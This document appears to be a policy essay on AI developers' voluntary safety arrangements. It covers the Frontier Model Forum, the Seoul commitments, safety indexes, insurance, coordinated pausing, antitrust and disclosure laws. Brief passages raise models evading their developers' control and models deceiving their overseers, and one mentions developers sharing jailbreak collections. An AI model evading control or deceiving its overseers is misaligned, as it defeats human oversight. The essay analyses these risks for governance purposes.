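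Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' safety association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. It still had six members at the end of 2025, none of them xAI or a Chinese developer.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or widely deploy frontier models, has a record of safety and intends to contribute. One executive from each member company sits on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Nuclear executives also dominate the board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but INPO sends teams into their plants. The Forum's report mentions no inspections, ratings or penalties. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, while INPO's budget is about 37 times as large.

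Most of the Forum's output is guidance. In May 2025, for example, it described an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, which has made 23 grants. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test that measures whether a model can give practical help with experiments on viruses.

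Members of the Forum agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports in its *Progress Update* that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The exchange is voluntary and confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member is withholding something.

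The Forum works mainly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, which most developers accept as dangerous. Its members also use it for commercial purposes. Roya TV's *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum to catch rivals, especially in China, who train cheap imitations on the answers of American models. American officials think this copying costs the companies billions of dollars a year. The imitations may also lack safeguards, so stopping the copying could serve safety as well as profit.

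By the four-part test, the Forum is a useful place to share research but hardly a regulator. Membership costs companies of this size almost nothing, nobody outside checks what members do, and the Forum has published no measure of whether its work has reduced the hazard.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

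As written, the commitments could be very expensive to keep, much more so than anything in the cigarette makers' advertising code. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, and the commitments contain no penalty. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, 60 per cent of the signatories.

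The order in which companies published their safety frameworks supports the idea that developers' beliefs affect their safety measures. The three worried developers published theirs before anyone had set a deadline: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs after promising governments they would.

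Some of these promises now have legal force. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine per violation is less than a millionth of that. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

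The frameworks therefore meet more of the test's conditions than the Forum does. They can delay a release, outside evaluators examine some models, and breaches can lead to fines, though the fines come from governments. Researchers grade what companies write and disclose, but nobody has measured whether the frameworks have made a catastrophe less likely.

### How independent graders rank the developers

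The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. The institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades how companies manage risk, using criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The table lists each company's view of the danger, its SaferAI score from July 2025, its result in the December 2025 index, and its response to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

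| Developer | View of losing control of AI | Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts the danger | 2.67 (C+) | 35% | Signed |
| OpenAI | Accepts the danger | 2.31 (C+) | 33% | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Accepts the danger | 2.08 (C) | 20% | Signed |
| xAI | Accepts the danger | 1.17 (D) | 18% | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Long sceptical, now milder | 1.10 (D) | 22% | Refused |
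| DeepSeek | Says little | 1.02 (D) | Not graded | Did not sign |

Three of the four worried companies did much better than Meta in the Safety Index. xAI did not, although Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals. In SaferAI's ratings, Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI considered all the scores weak. In a fuller study published in December 2025, its researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them only 8 to 35 per cent.

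In the latest index, for summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole still failed on existential threats. The same week, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reported that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

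The graders' own views of the risk probably raise the scores of companies that share them. A company that thinks AI will never escape control has no reason to write a plan for controlling superintelligence, and it loses marks for not having one. But this penalty explains little of the gap between companies. In December 2025 no company got better than a D (1 point) for existential safety, so if the six areas count equally, that area can account for at most 0.17 of the 1.57 points between Anthropic and Meta. The graders' views could also affect scores in other areas, since graders must decide how thorough a test for dangerous capabilities should be. However, the graders also criticise companies that warn about extinction, as when the 2026 panel singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

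Wang, Huang and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by judging companies against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies had agreed with the Biden administration to test their models, protect them from theft and share information about risks. The researchers turned these promises into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over 50 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

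A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it. Scores based on disclosure favour companies that publish a lot, and worried companies tend to publish more about safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers are so secretive about their testing and governance that outsiders can hardly verify what they say.

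Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most AI developers have. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This resembles INPO's visiting teams more closely than anything else in the AI industry, but Anthropic chose the evaluators and no rule requires it to invite them again.

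### Sceptics who promised and believers who loosened

Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, while its chief AI scientist was still dismissing the idea that AI threatened human existence. The company promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. But the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and a risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A company can accept such a rule while expecting never to apply it. Nvidia published a framework too, although its chief executive complains about doomsday stories.

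xAI had more reason to act, by its founder's own account, and was slower. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version and finished it in August. In July it had released Grok 4, its strongest model at the time, about six weeks before it published a safety report on it. Google was also late with a report in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first safety document about three weeks afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

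Two of the most worried companies have weakened their frameworks and cited competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly announce that it was relaxing them.

Anthropic's change was bigger. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. The new policy committed Anthropic to delaying development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic gave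 up its most demanding commitment, but it also promised to disclose more through regular reports on the risks of its models.

Companies worried about AI risks have continued to release stronger models, sometimes in stages. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders for about two weeks before opening it to paying customers on 13 October 2026. In Google's own tests, the new model could carry out all 12 simulated cyberattacks, compared with five for the previous generation, but it broke safety rules about half as often. Meta released the weights of a large model to approved users that same week. Developers cannot recall copies of released weights, though they can withdraw access to models that run on their own computers.

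At least two delays were not voluntary in the ordinary sense. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, then released the model to everyone on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities.

### Positions on regulation

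The EU published its AI code of practice in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. These decisions fit the companies' stated beliefs fairly well, but Meta must obey the Act even without signing, so signing was mainly a choice about how to show compliance.

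Developers divided less neatly over American bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass-casualty harm. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed the milder transparency bill that became law in 2025, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU code instead.

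In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against AI regulation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Brockman has since joined Altman in calling for limits on how far AI can surpass people. He may have changed his mind, or he may want developers to design the limits themselves.

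In October 2026 Politico published a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The bill disappointed many of the company's allies. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that safety campaigners thought it weaker than the main bill Congress already had. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. Anthropic has supported more regulation than its competitors, but it apparently still wanted it to be difficult for the government to stop a model.

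The developers' disagreement has also affected plans for a stronger industry body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis proposed one in July 2026, prompting talks between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is FINRA, which American brokerage firms run themselves. A government agency oversees FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to belong, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

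The three companies had wanted federal oversight for their body too. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of a report by the news site The Information, says the White House drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce its standards.

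Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first evaluations. Sceptical companies can therefore weaken a scheme without joining it, by persuading the government to give it no power. The cigarette makers and oil companies that lobbied against regulation mostly agreed with each other, whereas some of the largest AI companies asked for oversight and others helped to stop it.

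### Withholding the cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a danger that both companies acknowledged. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

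*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) points out that joint statements between the two rivals are rare. This hazard was much easier to agree on than loss of control. A flaw in the mathematics either exists or doesn't, and each company had found such weaknesses itself, so neither had to trust a competitor's warning or estimate the probability of something that had never happened.

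Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the encryption weaknesses their models had found to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone described the discoveries as a serious danger to the encryption of sensitive data. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

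By the four-part test, this restraint is real but narrow. The companies gave up publishing important results, so they lose some prestige but probably few sales. They are also moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, but their customers would want that anyway. Officials know about the findings, but the public cannot check how well the companies guard them, and the statement mentions no penalty for a leak. If the restrictions work, the evidence will be an absence of attacks. The restrictions bind only two companies, and a third developer could find the same weaknesses at any time.

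### AI beside the older industries

Misuse and loss of control differ on the same points as the older hazards did, so they need separate rows.

| Hazard | Do firms acknowledge it? | Did outside pressure come first? | Who can punish a laggard? | Does the remedy cut sales of the core product? | How far do the measures meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Most do | Partly, though three frameworks came before the Seoul deadline | Governments, for some failures | Usually not, since a model can refuse dangerous requests | Partly |
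| Loss of control of AI | Some do | Partly, as for misuse | Governments, with few powers to stop a model | Yes, if it means slower development | Barely |

As in the earlier cases, companies have done more about the hazard that most of them admit, which is also cheaper to control. AI differs from most of those cases because the leading companies also publicly accept the hazard that is more expensive to control. The closest parallel is BP, which broke with the other oil companies on climate change but did little about the emissions from the fuel it sold.

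### Why a worried company may not act alone

Kierans and colleagues argue that competition gives developers a reason to put new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. This can happen even if every company fully believes in the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two developers are about to release new models, and a catastrophe at either would cost each of them $300 billion. Either developer can spend six months on extra safety work, which it thinks would cut the chance of a catastrophe from its own model by 4 percentage points and so reduce its expected loss by $12 billion. But if it delays its release and its rival does not, it loses customers worth $20 billion to the rival. Delaying would leave it $8 billion worse off on average, so it releases the model without the extra work.

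If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each only $2 billion. The danger falls by 8 points, which is worth $24 billion to each, so both are $22 billion better off than if neither had waited. Two worried companies should therefore be eager to agree to wait.

Companies that believed the safety work was useful would be easier to hold to the agreement, but they would still be tempted to break it. A company that secretly released early would win $20 billion in business and save the $2 billion cost of waiting, but take on $12 billion in extra risk, for a net gain of $10 billion. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than $10 billion. A company that thought the safety work useless would expect to gain the full $22 billion by cheating, so the penalty would have to exceed that.

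A company that was worried enough would still act alone. With these figures, it would wait if it thought the safety work would cut the risk by more than about 7 percentage points. Competition also matters less to a company with a comfortable lead or no close rival. Ethyl could stop selling leaded gasoline in 1925 partly because nobody else was selling it.

Competition can also be a convenient excuse, since outsiders cannot easily tell how much business a company would lose. Anthropic's explanation is easier to test because the policy it adopted in February 2026 lists the conditions under which the company would delay. By September Anthropic was leading the race, according to Karpf, and Dario Amodei was warning that a swarm of AI agents could soon cause enormous damage. Both conditions may have been met, but Anthropic's leaders decide whether they have been.

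## Safety arrangements that do not require agreement about the risk

Two worried developers would gain by agreeing to wait for each other, but some of their competitors are not worried. A sceptical company may still take precautions if refusing them would leave it worse off. An insurer, a contract, an industry inspectorate or a government could each create that incentive, even if the company's managers do not believe AI is dangerous.

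### Insurance and pooled liability

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes accidents less likely overall. Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful when somebody else will pay (moral hazard). Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, charging it more if it is careless, or refusing to cover it until it adopts particular safeguards. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

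Suppose a law makes every developer buy $2 billion of cover. A sceptical developer puts the yearly chance of a claim that large at 1 in 10,000, so it thinks the cover is worth $200,000 a year. The insurer thinks the chance is 1 in 100 and charges $20 million. If the insurer believes that a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk, it can take $10 million off the premium, and the sceptic saves a net $5 million by installing the safeguard. But the sceptic would not have bought the policy voluntarily. Trout expects overconfident companies to buy too little insurance, which is one reason he wants to make it compulsory.

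He thinks overconfidence is a particular problem in AI, because the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if five developers all mean well, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them will make that mistake, assuming their mistakes are independent.

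Trout's main precedent is nuclear power, where the utilities' mutual insurer (owned by its policyholders) covers only INPO members. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for worse ones, but it was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Congress had also made operators liable for each other's accidents in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and this had not led them to set up anything like INPO. Trout concludes that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers because their owners profit from having fewer accidents. The accident also changed operators' attitudes, which makes the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that pooled liability was not enough by itself.

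Insurance can fail in other ways. A liability insurer saves money by preventing lawsuits as well as accidents, and some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. Insurers competing for a new market may charge too little and wait to see what claims arrive. Insurers also struggle with harm that takes decades to appear, such as asbestos disease. In the studies Trout cites, insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes increased small, frequent ones.

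Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that a few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and not buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. He expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual or force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

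The insurance market is mostly moving away from covering AI. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI, although nobody knew how many would adopt them and some might charge extra instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Munich Re and several start-ups sell AI cover, but Trout found that it was for small and medium-sized accidents.

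Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, October 2026). The company also warned that its own policies might be insufficient, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig).

Critics of Trout's approach doubt that insurers can price a danger with no record of claims. He replies that insurers have handled rare disasters fairly well when they knew about them, as with reactor accidents, and badly when they had not considered them, as with business losses from pandemic lockdowns. Insurers could also base premiums on the size of a developer's business and require basic safeguards.

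The limit on what an insurer pays seems a bigger problem. If a safeguard cuts the chance of a $300 billion disaster by 1 percentage point, it is worth $3 billion to society but only $20 million to an insurer whose losses are capped at $2 billion. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, and hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also help prevent extinction.

### Promises that depend on a test

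Companies that disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what evidence would show that it had arrived. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed these tests, its developer would pause related work and tell the others, who would also pause until adequate safeguards were ready.

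Suppose two developers consider such an agreement, and a joint pause would cost each of them $2 billion. The worried developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model will fail the test, so it expects to lose $1 billion. The sceptic puts the chance at 2 per cent and expects to lose $40 million. If signing would earn the sceptic $100 million worth of goodwill from customers and officials, it should sign.

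Once a model fails the test, pausing will cost the sceptic the full $2 billion. The result may have changed its mind about the danger. But if it decides that the test was misleading and only its rival pauses, it can gain $22 billion by carrying on, because it avoids that cost and can take $20 billion of business. Losing $100 million of goodwill will not stop it from doing so; that would take a penalty above $22 billion. The best time to agree on that penalty is at the start, when a sceptic that intends to keep its word thinks it will almost certainly never have to pause.

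A company can also escape a conditional promise by deciding for itself whether the condition has been met. DuPont made such a promise about CFCs and Robert Kehoe made one about leaded gasoline, and the companies involved went on disputing the evidence for years.

AI developers' promises have had mixed results. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the stronger safeguards its policy required. But about a week earlier it had narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could still sell the model with the safeguards in place, so this promise was much easier to keep than a promise to pause.

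The strongest objection to conditional promises is that the parties may disagree about the test as much as about the danger. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, but developers have not agreed on what result would show that a model could escape their control. A company can also avoid failing by testing less. An outside tester would help prevent this, as would a rule that changes to the test apply only to models whose training has not yet begun.

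### An inspectorate and the antitrust problem

An industry body could run the tests and inspect its members. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses lessons from aviation and nuclear power to make recommendations for national regulators and AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. It argues that voluntary schemes can be important because they use companies' own expertise and resources. The evidence comes from accident statistics and case histories in two industries where safety was already paramount, so it is less certain how well the argument applies to developers who doubt the danger.

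Aviation has a reporting system that does not require pilots to agree about the risk. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, so even a pilot who thinks the mistake was harmless has a reason to report it. An AI inspectorate could offer developers similar protection for reporting near misses, but this would motivate them only if a regulator could otherwise punish them.

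Punishing a member is harder, partly because of antitrust law. American companies may usually write safety standards together, but they take a legal risk if they agree to limit what they sell or to shut out a competitor. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. A court might also rule against AI developers who agreed among themselves to delay their models for six months.

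Antitrust law guards against real abuses. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 1980 makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep a competitor's plastic conduit out of the electrical code. A body run by three leading AI developers could likewise write standards that hurt companies releasing open models. It could probably publish test results or withdraw a certificate after a fair hearing without breaking the law, but joint fines or an agreement to cut off a company's chip supply would be much riskier legally.

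Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 2004 law reduced the damages that standards bodies can owe if they notify the government of their work, and a 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks. Neither covers an agreement to delay a product. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has broader protection because a statute authorises it and a government agency supervises its rules. Trout suggests that a compulsory mutual insurer could give AI developers similar protection when they cooperate on safety. Any exemption for AI should be limited to specific safety measures and supervised by a regulator, because companies may also want one for agreements that benefit them financially. Cigarette makers wanted an exemption before they jointly gave up broadcast advertising, and giving it up probably saved them money.

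### Duties of disclosure and outside audit

Some duties already apply to companies whatever they believe. The main laws in force in late 2026 are Californian and European.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
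| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself |

New York has passed a law similar to California's, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

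California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. A large developer that considers this implausible must still publish how it assesses the possibility. Under the EU's code of practice, companies must also assess the risk of loss of control, and those that sign its safety chapter are generally expected to bring in independent evaluators.

A sceptical developer's account can be short, however. California mainly holds companies to what they have published, so a worried developer that promises more takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. This gives worried companies a reason to want common requirements. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks in November after delaying the training of its next model, according to Sellers's *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (2026).

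Audits have limits too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares them with independent review in clinical trials and mandatory incident reporting in aviation, but notes that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without learning whether the model is safe.

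### Reluctant compliance or a long wait

One view is that no such arrangement can replace a shared belief in the danger, because companies that doubt it will do the minimum. Good evidence for this includes the weak age checks that social media companies used in Australia. Much of safety also depends on judgements that a rule cannot specify, such as whether to investigate a strange test result the night before a release.

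Industries that waited for agreement about a hazard have usually acted only after an accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety were all set up after disasters, and the dispute over lead in exhaust lasted about half a century. Sceptics can fairly answer that some feared disasters never happen and that precautions against them waste money. That objection justifies starting with cheap requirements, such as reporting incidents and protecting models from theft, rather than having no requirements at all.

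Rules on lead in gasoline and on reactor workers' radiation doses also worked without agreement about the danger. Inspectors could measure the results by testing a gallon of fuel or reading a worker's radiation badge. An inspector can also check whether an AI developer reported an incident, secured its models or waited for an outside test before a release. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model would deceive the people controlling it, so detecting this still depends heavily on whether the developer's staff take the danger seriously enough to keep looking.
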